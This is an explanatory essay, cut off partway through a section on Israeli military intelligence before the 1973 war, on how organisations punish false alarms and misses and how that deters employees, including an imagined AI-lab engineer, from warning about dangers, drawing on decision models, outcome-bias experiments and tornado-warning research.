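# False alarms, missed dangers and careers: how organisations treat people who warn, and what it means for AI risk warnings

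## How personal penalties change the decision to warn

Organisations often learn of a danger from someone who works for them. An intelligence analyst may see signs that a neighbouring army is about to attack, or a researcher at an AI company may come to think that a new system is unsafe. Each has to decide whether to tell the people who could act. If they warn, it may prove to be a false alarm, which here means only that the event does not happen. A miss is a real danger that nobody warned about, or one where somebody stopped the warning before it reached those who could act. False alarms and misses can both damage careers, and people know this when they decide whether to warn.

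Suppose an engineer at an AI lab tells her managers that a model due for release has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would do $1 billion of damage. The managers release it anyway and nothing happens. That is consistent with her estimate, which implies no damage 19 times out of 20, but her colleagues may well remember this as the time she was wrong.

People use the words "false alarm" for at least four different things. If the evidence in front of her supported a figure of 5%, the engineer gave a justified warning of an unlikely event. If the managers had listened and repaired a real flaw, it would have been an averted event, with no damage because the warning worked. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers gave Y2K as a much-debated example in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011). Programmers spent years repairing computers that might have failed when the date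 changed to 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs were needed. The engineer may also have been careless, if ten minutes with the test logs would have shown her that the flaw belonged to an older version. Or she may have been dishonest, and said 5% to delay a rival team when she believed the figure was one in a thousand. All four look alike from a distance, because in each case someone gave a warning and the event did not happen.

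### When an organisation should want to hear

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy cries "Wolf!" two or three times when there is no wolf, and the villagers ignore him when one does come. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) asked whether the usual moral, that nobody believes a liar even when he tells the truth, is too harsh on the boy. They estimated the villagers' costs in modern money. If six villagers respond, each loses an hour's work at $10, for a total of $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. Responding is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. An honest boy who put the chance at 11% should have shouted, even though most of his warnings would have been false alarms.

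The same reasoning gives a warning threshold, the probability above which to raise the alarm, for any organisation. Let p be the probability of harm, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would prevent. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, so on average it costs pL. It pays to act when pL is greater than C, which is to say when

p > C/L.

If repairing the flaw costs the lab $10 million and prevents a loss of $1 billion, the threshold for acting is a 1% chance of the loss. At a 5% chance, doing nothing costs $50 million on average and acting costs $10 million. The managers should have listened, even though they would have spent the money for nothing in 19 out of 20 such cases.

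The threshold doubles to 2% if the repair works only half the time. If outsiders would bear most of the damage and the lab would lose only $100 million, the lab's own threshold rises to 10%, while society's stays at 1%. A warning also usually leads to an inquiry before a $10 million repair. If a $100,000 review could settle whether the flaw exists, it is worth doing at a probability of about 0.01%, so the threshold for speaking up should be far lower than the threshold for stopping a release.

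One respectable argument for a higher threshold is that an audience may stop responding after too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith included this effect when they calculated the best threshold for issuing a warning. They assumed, as the simplest case, that the share of people who comply with a warning equals the probability threshold at which forecasters issue it, and that forecasts of every probability are equally common. When acting costs little relative to the loss, the best threshold is then about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. The figure depends heavily on the assumption about compliance, and they say that the real relationship between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood. They also point out that the problem comes from issuing yes-or-no warnings. A forecaster who gives the probability instead does not have to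 guess how many false alarms people will tolerate.

### What the employee stands to lose

The engineer stands to lose her reputation, her bonus or her job, but she does not pay the $10 million or lose the $1 billion. Let f be the penalty she suffers for a false alarm and m the penalty for a miss. Others can punish her for a miss only if they find out that she knew of the danger and stayed silent. Let v be the chance that they do. Assume for now that her warning does not change whether the event happens.

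If she warns, the event fails to happen with probability 1 − p and she pays f, so warning costs her (1 − p)f on average. If she stays silent, the event happens with probability p, and she then pays m with probability v, so silence costs her pvm. Warning is the better choice when pvm is greater than (1 − p)f. Rearranged, that is

p > f/(f + vm).

Suppose her penalty for a miss is four times her penalty for a false alarm (f = 1 and m = 4), and there is a one in four chance that anyone traces her silence (v = 0.25). Then vm is 1 and her threshold is 1/2. She keeps quiet about any danger she thinks less likely than not, while her employer would want to hear about anything above 1%. For the 5% flaw, her expected penalty is 0.95 if she speaks and 0.05 if she does not. That is 19 times as high for speaking, even though the company punishes misses four times as hard as false alarms.

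Her threshold would fall to the employer's 1% only if vm were 99 times f. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty for a miss would have to be 396 times the penalty for a false alarm, which is hard to imagine in any normal workplace. Better detection would not be enough either, because her threshold would still be 20% even if the employer discovered every failure to warn. Cutting the penalty for false alarms works much better. If f fell from 1 to 0.01 and nothing else changed, her threshold would fall to about 1%.

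The model leaves out conscience. Someone who would feel terrible about the harm has a reason to warn even if nobody would ever find out they had stayed silent. This presumably explains why some people warn even when silence would be better for their careers, but an employer would be unwise to count on it.

Things get worse for the engineer if her managers listen. Suppose that a heeded warning always averts the event. Nobody then sees the disaster that would have proved her right, and if her managers judge her by whether it came, she pays f every time she warns. Silence still costs her pvm, so the condition becomes

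p > f/(vm).

With the same numbers the right-hand side is 1. No probability is greater than 1, so she never warns. Even if she is certain of the disaster, she gains nothing by speaking. If heeded warnings avert the event half the time, her threshold is 67%. So the better her managers are at preventing harm, the worse her position becomes, unless somebody checks whether the danger was real. That may be easy for a software flaw, because the people who repair it can record that they found it, but impossible for an attack that the enemy called off.

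### Readiness to warn and ability to tell

An employer could set f to zero for everybody. The engineer would then have nothing to lose by warning of any danger, however remote, and so would her careless and dishonest colleagues. Whether the many resulting warnings would be useful depends on how well the people giving them can tell real dangers from harmless signs.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, keeps this ability, called discrimination, apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Two numbers describe a person who warns. Her hit rate is the share of real dangers that she warns about. Her false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that she warns about. (Weather forecasters sometimes use the second term for the share of *warnings* that prove false, which can be a very different number.)

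Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, also from 2011, explain the theory with analysts who have to tell stable authoritarian regimes from unstable ones. Some cases are easy, but in others the evidence is ambiguous or misleading, and a stable regime can look unstable or an unstable one stable. Analysts will make mistakes in these harder cases however hard their superiors press them, but they can choose which kind of mistake to risk more. One analyst might accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and an equally skilled colleague might do the opposite. On a graph of hit rates against false-alarm rates, the two sit at different points on the same curve. Penalties can move analysts along that curve, but only better evidence or better analysis can move them to a higher one, where they get more hits for the same number of false alarms.

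A weather-forecasting example from *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) quantifies this. In it, a hazard strikes on one day in 30, and protecting against it costs a tenth as much as the damage it causes. The odds of a warning are ten times higher on a dangerous day than on a harmless one. The first four rows below come from the curve with this odds ratio, and the last shows what would happen if better evidence raised the ratio from ten to thirty.

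| Where the forecaster sets the threshold | Harmless days with a warning | Dangerous days with a warning | Warnings that prove false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1% | 9% | 76% |
| Lowest average cost | 8% | 47% | 83% |
| Smallest extreme losses | 23% | 75% | 90% |
| Very low | 50% | 91% | 94% |
| Better evidence, 8% of harmless days | 8% | 72% | 76% |

At the setting with the lowest average cost, five out of six warnings are false alarms. A user who worries more about the rare terrible month than the average one should accept even more, nine false alarms in every ten warnings. An overseer who saw only the last column would probably conclude that the forecaster was incompetent and demand fewer false alarms. The forecaster could comply by moving to the setting in the top row, but would then miss 91% of the dangerous days.

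Even with a low threshold, though, the person warning must be able to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. Stephenson derives a condition for warnings to be worth more than never acting, and it is harder to meet when the danger is rare. At the lab's 1% threshold, if a type of flaw affects one model in a thousand, acting on an employee's warnings is worthwhile only if she is at least ten times as likely to warn when the flaw is there as when it is not. Somebody who objects to every release is equally likely to warn in either case and so fails the test. This is the practical difference between a person whose warnings are justified even though most don't come true and a person who is merely anxious.

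### Accountability ping-pong

Overseers who respond to the latest failure tend to push for a change in the threshold for warning, because that can change fastest. Tetlock and Mellers call the result "accountability ping-pong". Critics attack an intelligence agency for a miss, so it lowers its threshold. The lower threshold produces false alarms and a reputation for crying wolf. The agency then raises the threshold to repair its reputation, which makes another miss more likely. In their main example, critics blamed US agencies first for failing to piece together the evidence before the September 11 attacks, and then for inferring too much from the evidence about Iraqi weapons.

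The engineer's formula shows the same swing. After a scandal over a miss, her employer raises the penalty for misses tenfold, so m is 40, vm is 10, and her threshold drops from 50% to 9%. Months later, an expensive false alarm embarrasses the lab, which raises the penalty for false alarms tenfold too, and her threshold returns to 50%. With both penalties ten times their original size, she is presumably more frightened, but she is no better at recognising a dangerous flaw.

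Training can have the same one-sided effect. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, complain that intelligence agencies constantly warn analysts about overconfidence and hardly ever about underconfidence. They suspect that this mostly makes analysts hedge more, and cite studies that found underconfidence in strategic intelligence forecasts. Those findings fit their suspicion but do not prove that the training caused the underconfidence.

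The engineer has a third choice that the formula leaves out. She can hedge, wording her warning so vaguely that nobody can hold her to it. Tetlock and Mellers regard this as a rational response to unpredictable blame, and they think most intelligence estimates rely on words too vague to test. Such words make a warning harder for its reader to use. Mandel and Tetlock retell the story of Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, who asked his colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia in 1951. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Such wording protects the writer from both f and m. A manager with a 1% threshold should act on any of those readings, but a manager with a 50% threshold cannot tell whether to act.

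### Judging a decision by how it turned out

All of this assumes that employers punish false alarms even when the warning was justified. There is good evidence of outcome bias in other kinds of decision, meaning that people judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate descriptions of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. They knew the odds in both cases, so they learned nothing new about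 the quality of the decision from his death.

The sample was tiny, and each student saw both versions, so some repeated their earlier rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. In some versions the physician decided and in others the patient did. Across both, the average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and their average ratings were still 1.71 and 0.96. Neither experiment was about warnings, but a manager who looks back at a false alarm is in much the same position as these participants, and there is no obvious reason why managers would judge differently.

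Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can be fair evidence about the quality of a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A manager who can see only that a warning failed to come true can reasonably think a little less of the reasoning behind it. He loses that justification once he has the engineer's evidence and her stated probability, written down at the time. A dated record therefore helps honest employees a good deal, and it is also the best way to catch careless ones.

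### Process and outcome accountability

An employer who wants to avoid outcome bias might judge staff by how they reached their assessments (process accountability) rather than by whether the assessments proved right (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each and do not think either is clearly better.

The argument for judging people on their process starts from fairness. People do not control whether a 5% event happens, and if their pay depends on it, they protect themselves. They may stay close to the consensus forecast, reasoning that the boss cannot fire everyone, or insist that a failed prediction was only early. They may also game the measure. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to produce the required increase. An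 analyst could game an accuracy target by adding easy questions to her list. Accuracy is also hard to establish. When people avert an event they predicted, its absence counts against them, and deadlines are arbitrary. Someone who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up in five to ten years was wrong about the timing, since it broke up in 1991, but was much closer to the truth than the expert consensus of 1988.

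Laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability too. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review studies in which it improved the calibration of probability judgements (the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen) and made people less inclined to keep spending on something that was failing. They doubt that these benefits carry over to real workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators liked, so they had to think broadly enough to satisfy anybody. Employees usually know what their managers like and can conform to it.

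The main argument against process accountability is that it can turn into ritual, with staff putting their effort into looking rigorous. It also gives a manager who dislikes a warning a way to attack it, since he can always find fault with how somebody reached it. Tetlock and Mellers raise the possibility that supervisors give better marks for process to analysts they agree with, and recommend that agencies check whether those marks predict accuracy. Being judged partly on results can protect a dissenter. She may suffer for an unpopular view this year, but she may also get credit later if it proves right.

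Organisations can judge people partly by results and partly by whether they followed the rules. Some banks let traders profit from good results only within limits on risk, and a trader who breaks the limits can lose her job even if she makes a great deal of money by doing so. The equivalent for warnings would be to dismiss nobody for a false alarm, but to discipline people who skipped the checks or misstated the evidence, even when the danger turned out to be real.

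The "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence of false alarms, as Tetlock and Mellers call it, fits badly with any of these systems. It holds that underestimating an enemy is so much worse than overestimating him that an analyst does well to inflate the probability. An engineer who believes 5% but expects her managers to ignore anything below 20% faces the same temptation. If she says 25%, her justified warning becomes a dishonest one, though her motives may be good. The remedy is for managers to say openly how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one miss, and for the engineer to report what she believes. At a lab with a 1% threshold, her estimate of 5% would already be five times the level required.

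Outcome accountability also requires far more warnings than most people will ever give. A single result can't show that a 5% forecast was wrong. Suppose the engineer warns about ten independent dangers, correctly giving each a 5% chance. There is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of them happens, which would leave the engineer with a record of ten false alarms despite accurate estimates.

Her managers can learn very little from that record. If they initially thought she was equally likely to be perfectly calibrated or to give worthless warnings that never came true, ten false alarms should raise the probability that her warnings were worthless from 50% to only about 63%. Ten false alarms in a row would be strong evidence against someone who had put each danger at 50%, because a calibrated forecaster would have such a run about once in a thousand times. Managers therefore need to know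 the probabilities a person gave to judge their record, and for unlikely dangers the evidence builds up very slowly. An engineer who gave one calibrated 5% warning a year would need 14 years before it was more likely than not that at least one had come true.

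## Experiments on people who warn and data on storm warnings

The engineer's formula assumes that people expect blame for a false alarm and that some keep quiet because of it. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Crying wolf*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford with ten studies and 5,342 participants.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks. They believed there was a 5% chance that a virus would emerge within three years that would kill millions of people without a vaccine. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged. Half the participants read that their identity would be public if they warned, and the other half read that it would stay secret. Both groups read that decision-makers would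 take them seriously.

If the virus would kill two million people, a 5% chance comes to 100,000 deaths on average, so the vaccine would cost $100,000 for each death it prevented. Rich countries routinely pay far more than that to prevent a death. The decision should have been easy, but people were still less willing to warn under their own names.

In the next study, some of the 539 American participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing one million, so the average harm was about the same. In both scenarios, they planned to warn publicly but could pay to do it anonymously, and the researchers asked how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous. Participants were more willing to pay when the storm was unlikely. The 381 people in China who answered a Mandarin version were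 more willing to pay than the Americans for both storms. The researchers suggest that a more collectivist culture might make people worry more about what others think, but they call for more research.

Two further studies surveyed people who might have to give such warnings in real life. In one, 498 elected local officials in the US imagined that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They could alert the public in a newspaper article, signed or anonymous. In the other, 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences imagined warning society about two risks from advanced AI, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. The table gives the average answers.

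| Participants | Question | Average where the researchers expected more reluctance | Average in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 US adults | How likely they were to warn (1–7) | 4.56 (public) | 5.25 (anonymous) |
| 397 US adults | Concern about blame | 4.12 (public) | 2.90 (anonymous) |
| 539 US adults | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 (1% storm) | 3.24 (99% storm) |
| 539 US adults | Fear of blame | 4.39 (1% storm) | 3.65 (99% storm) |
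| 498 local officials | Signed or anonymous article (1–5) | 3.87 (1% loss) | 4.14 (99% loss) |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 (unlikely, severe) | 2.96 (likely, moderate) |

A high score from the officials must mean a preference for signing, because they wanted anonymity more for the unlikely loss and gave it the lower score. Both averages are above the midpoint of 3, so officials on average leaned towards signing in both cases, though slightly less when the loss was unlikely.

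### How much the scenarios can show

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because they are statistically significant and point the same way in very different groups. It is much harder to say how many warnings the reluctance would suppress. A fall in the average from 5.25 to 4.56 could mean that everybody became slightly less keen to warn, in which case nearly all of them might still do so, or that about one person in nine went from certain to warn to certain not to. Even under their own names, participants were on average more inclined to warn than not, scoring above the midpoint of 4.

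Nobody in these studies risked their job by answering, which suggests that the effect could be larger in real life. It could also be smaller, because a real expert who believed that millions might die would presumably feel that more keenly than someone reading a paragraph about it. The AI researchers only rated how much they would worry about criticism, so their answers do not show that any of them would have stayed silent.

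The results are also hard to interpret because anonymity protects people from threats and reporters as well as from blame for being wrong. The storm study partly avoids this problem, because a warning about either storm would attract attention. But the unlikely storm was also a hundred times deadlier, and someone who announces that 100 million people may die could fear ridicule for the size of the claim, whatever the odds. The paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and no outside group seems to have repeated the studies. Joshua Lewis (2025), one of the four authors, left it off a CV that lists eight other working papers, though that may mean nothing.

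The evidence that false alarms attract blame is more direct. Caviola and colleagues asked judges and lawyers about warnings, after Baron and Hershey had tested outcome bias with medical decisions. The judges and lawyers found a decision to warn less justifiable when the danger had not occurred. If people trained to judge conduct fairly do this, the engineer is probably right to expect it of her managers.

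### Going first and giving a number

People in the same set of studies were much more likely to warn of an unlikely danger if others had already done so, since any blame would then be shared. They were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence. Nobody will question an astronomer's judgement if an asteroid that anyone can see through a telescope misses, but an engineer whose warning rests on a chain of arguments about how a model might behave lacks that protection.

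A simulation in the paper showed how the first warning can set off others. When several experts have noticed the same danger, the one with the highest estimate of it, or the least concern for her reputation, speaks first. That lowers the risk to the next expert's reputation, and so on. This is an argument for letters with many signatures, and for asking all the experts at once so that nobody has to volunteer.

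The paper also tested whether it helps to state the odds. An engineer who puts the chance of a failure at 5%, for example, tells everyone in advance that it probably won't happen. When a danger had not materialised, participants placed more trust in the person who had warned of it, and blamed her less, if she had said how likely she thought it was.

A low probability also makes a warning less believable at the time it is given. Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023), in *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, asked 389 policymakers to rate two statements from an imaginary UN climate report. One gave a 5% chance that temperatures would rise by at least 6.3°F, and the other gave a 95% chance that they would rise by at least 3.8°F. Both could come from the same forecast, but the policymakers found the 5% statement less credible. So did 308 judges and lawyers. In both groups the gap was only about a quarter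 of the typical spread in ratings. It was roughly twice that among 201 doctors, who rated estimates of 2.5% and 97.5% for the effect of an exercise programme on hospital stays.

Stating the probability therefore loses the engineer some credibility now but protects her reputation later. The researchers found that the loss of credibility was smaller when a statement contained two probabilities, such as a 5% chance of one temperature rise and a 1% chance of a larger one. She might likewise give a 5% chance of $1 billion in damage and a 1% chance of $5 billion. The wording may matter too. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich et al., 2025) found that people think a forecast has less evidence behind it when it describes an outcome as "unlikely" rather than as having "a small probability".

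It is unsettled whether any of this protects a reputation for long. *We might be wrong* (Collins and Hahn, 2019) concluded that hedging does not protect the speaker. A stated probability is different from a hedge, and a fair-minded manager can check it, but the finding is still a reason not to rely too heavily on one encouraging result.

### Overconfident and still reluctant

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), the largest study of how security officials judge uncertainty, suggests that they lean towards overestimating dangers, even if people are reluctant to warn about them. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. They made 63,130 judgements, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

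When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true statements, 0 for false ones), so lower is better. Anyone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence more than cancelled out its effect on their scores.

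They were also prone to false positives, which in this study means believing false statements. Friedman showed this with pairs of opposite questions. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons a suggestion might be true than reasons it might be false.

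Most of the statements were not about dangers, so the study does not show directly that officials overrate threats, although Friedman thinks the bias may contribute to that. At the low end of the scale they made the opposite mistake, as statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. An official who dismisses a danger as a one-in-ten chance may therefore be too relaxed about it, but the same can't be assumed for catastrophes that hardly ever happen. Friedman advises officials to treat "unlikely" as closer to 40% than 10%, which might suit a survey in which many of the statements are true, but would be absurd for the engineer's flaw.

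Someone can overestimate a danger and still not report it, because their estimate may be below the level at which they would speak up. Suppose the real chance of a flaw is 5% and an engineer believes it is 20%, four times too high. Her employer would want to be warned of any chance above 1%, but she would give a warning only above 50%, so she says nothing.

Suppose ten engineers estimate the risk from the same flaw, and most say about 5% but one says 60%. If each warns managers only when their own estimate is at least 50%, the managers hear only from the engineer whose estimate is the least accurate. They will probably conclude that people who warn exaggerate, and they'll be right about the people they hear from. High penalties for false alarms would then make warnings both rarer and less accurate, and managers who saw the inaccurate ones might well raise the penalties again.

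Real intelligence forecasts can differ from survey answers. Friedman cites Mandel and Barnes, who examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. The contrast is consistent with the idea that people become more cautious when their names are attached, since the analysts wrote for their superiors while the surveys gave officials private feedback. But the analysts also had more time and knew their subject, and hard questions tend to make anybody look overconfident, so the comparison can't show whether the stakes explain the difference.

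Friedman also found that officials were more accurate if they spent about two minutes before the survey reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. The 689 who did so had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who read nothing (lower is better). Those who did the reading were still less accurate than someone who answered 50% every time. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution, and the reading did not address the reasons a well-informed person might keep an estimate to herself.

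### When silence is easy to see

Weather forecasters have the opposite problem to the engineer. Davies (2011), in the severe-weather blog post *Do we warn too much*, observed that forecasters usually get no reward for avoiding a false alarm by holding back in a marginal situation, but are "ruthlessly scrutinized" over notable storms. The two cases differ in v, the chance that others trace a miss to the person who stayed silent. For a forecaster, v is close to 1 because everybody knows whose job it was to warn of a tornado and whether they did.

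About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Much of this is due to the limits of radar and of tornado science, and the people under a warning may well prefer to have this many. But *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion. Forecasters also worry that false alarms will lead people to stop taking shelter. Because there are so many warnings, this is one of the few areas where researchers can look for such a cry-wolf effect in large amounts of data.

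The best-known evidence for the effect comes from casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Simmons and Sutter, used a regression on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the country with different false alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, even after allowing for such things as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

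This is a large effect on an important outcome, but the study has no data on how people responded to the sirens. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Poor radar coverage, for example, could cause both more false alarms and vaguer warnings.

Forecasters have since adopted "a higher threshold for warning", though their skill has not changed in recent years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They now raise fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. In signal detection terms, they have moved along the same curve. Simmons sees merit in this, because his results imply that fewer false alarms save lives. If the cry-wolf effect is weak, though, the extra misses may kill more people than the drop in false alarms saves.

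### Surveys of people who heard the warnings

Most research on other hazards has found no cry-wolf effect. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) review it in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. Dow and Cutter reported in 1998 that false alarms did not significantly affect whether people evacuated for later hurricanes, and in 2006 Barnes found much the same for floods. People often have only minutes to respond to a tornado warning, but they have days to follow a hurricane's track and decide for themselves whether to leave, so they may depend less on the record of whoever issues the evacuation order.

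To see what people did about tornadoes, Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received warnings between 2008 and 2010. They reached people within a month of each storm and compared their answers with each county's official record of false alarms. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But a county's official record did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

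This is odd, because on the usual account of the cry-wolf effect people notice the false alarms, lose trust and then stop responding. Perhaps the local history of false alarms influences people even though they can't report it. Or perhaps storms tend to look less threatening in counties with many false alarms, in which case people may be responding to how the storm looks rather than to past warnings.

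*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's official share of false alarms predicted neither how common residents thought false alarms were nor whether they took shelter. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who thought false alarms were more common were also more likely to take protective action. The simplest explanation may be that people who go to the basement at every warning have more chances to notice that nothing happened.

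The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. In the southeastern study, false alarms made up about 87% of warnings in the average respondent's county, with little variation around that figure. Because nearly everyone surveyed lived with a rate close to 90%, the study was unlikely to detect any difference between how people respond to rates of 50% and 90%. It also relied on people's own accounts of what they did. The null result still counts against a strong effect within the range studied, and is hard to reconcile, for instance, with the simple assumption in Roulston and Smith's model that compliance rises in step with the forecasters' threshold.

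In a study of attitudes cited by Lim and colleagues, Ripberger and others (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service, and with it people's stated intention to respond to future warnings. So an agency that raises its threshold for warning to protect its reputation can lose trust through missed tornadoes instead. What people say they would do about a hypothetical tornado is weaker evidence than what they did about a real one, but the finding still shows that audiences notice both kinds of error.

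### What people count as a false alarm

Part of the disagreement comes from how people define "false alarm". The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area during the warned period. If a tornado touches down just outside that area, or ten minutes late, the warning still counts as a false alarm. Someone who sees the fallen trees the next morning may conclude that the warning was right and they were lucky. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, the answers varied widely. Some treated a storm that changed direction as a near miss. Others counted any warning as false if their own property had not been at risk, and some thought of a siren going off by accident.

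The Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning was a false alarm, or why, so people have to work it out for themselves. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who issue warnings, recommends explaining why a false alarm happened and including the uncertainty in every warning. That seems sensible, though the evidence for including the uncertainty is much better than the evidence for explaining false alarms.

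In an experiment by the psychologists LeClerc and Joslyn at the University of Washington, participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt proved unnecessary. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but a modest reduction in false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the lesson for forecasters was to give a probability estimate with the warning.

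PreventionWeb described this experiment as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, while Lim and colleagues list it among studies that strongly suggest no effect. Both descriptions have some basis, because a very bad record did harm but small improvements to an ordinary record made no detectable difference. The second result matters more for an organisation deciding whether to suppress a few doubtful warnings to protect its credibility.

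The cry-wolf effect is clearest among people who work with automatic alarms. Designers usually set these to go off at the slightest deviation, so most of the alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites several studies in which frequent false alarms reduced operators' trust and made them slower and less likely to respond. An operator may hear the same alarm many times in a shift and learn almost immediately each time that nothing was wrong. Few people have that much experience with false tornado warnings, and nobody has it with false pandemic warnings.

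### From storms to rare dangers

A tornado warning takes little effort to obey, and people learn within the hour whether it was right. It also comes from an institution that is regularly proved right. If a quarter of warnings are correct and each is independent of the others, ten warnings have a 94% chance of including at least one real tornado, compared with about 40% for at least one correct warning among the engineer's ten, each with a 5% chance of being correct. Somebody who warns of rare catastrophes gets much less of the confirmation that keeps a weather service credible. Acting on each warning may also require billions of dollars rather than half an hour in the basement. The weather studies are therefore a doubtful guide to how audiences would treat repeated warnings of a new virus or a dangerous AI system.

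Some of the data from Lim and colleagues comes closer to that situation. About 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over the previous five years had been a false alarm. If people stopped listening to warnings that never came true locally, this group should have lowered the response in counties with bad records, but no such pattern appeared. These people would still have seen real tornadoes on the news, though, and some of the counties may have had only a few warnings.

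Carnation, a small city below a dam in Washington State, is a less comforting example. The dam's sirens had sounded a test every Wednesday for decades. In July 2020 they mistakenly sounded an evacuation order, and more false alarms followed. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a resident says that if the siren went off again she would wait and try to find out whether it was real, although she knows that waiting is probably the wrong decision. Each time the alarm sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site, and nobody else came. This is one town, and the cause was a faulty system rather than an honest estimate of a small risk. But the residents had never seen the dam fail, so they had no experience of a real danger to weigh against the false alarms.

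Volcanoes are perhaps a closer parallel to other rare dangers, because an evacuation is very expensive and an eruption may not follow. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) contrasts a false alarm with three failures to warn. In the 1970s the authorities evacuated people from around La Soufrière in the Caribbean. The feared eruption did not come, but later assessments judged the evacuation justified. The failures to warn before the eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew criticism for years. These cases suggest that people can forgive even a very expensive false alarm when the volcano showed visible signs of unrest and someone was responsible for monitoring it, though a handful of famous cases can't establish a rule.

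## Israeli military intelligence in 1973 and 2023

Wars are also rare, and the enemy can call off an attack at the last moment. Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, failed to warn of two major attacks, fifty years and one day apart. In both cases people inside Aman saw the danger, and there is considerable evidence about what they wrote beforehand and what happened to the officers who disagreed with them.

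### The spring alert of 1973

Eli Zeira became head of Aman in October 1972, when many people already saw him as a future chief of staff. The following spring, reports came in that Egypt planned to attack in mid-May to regain the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. The chief of staff, David Elazar, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, prepared the army for war in an alert called Blue-White. Zeira disagreed, saying that the Arabs would not fight because they knew they were not ready. Shortly afterwards the Egyptian army stood down.

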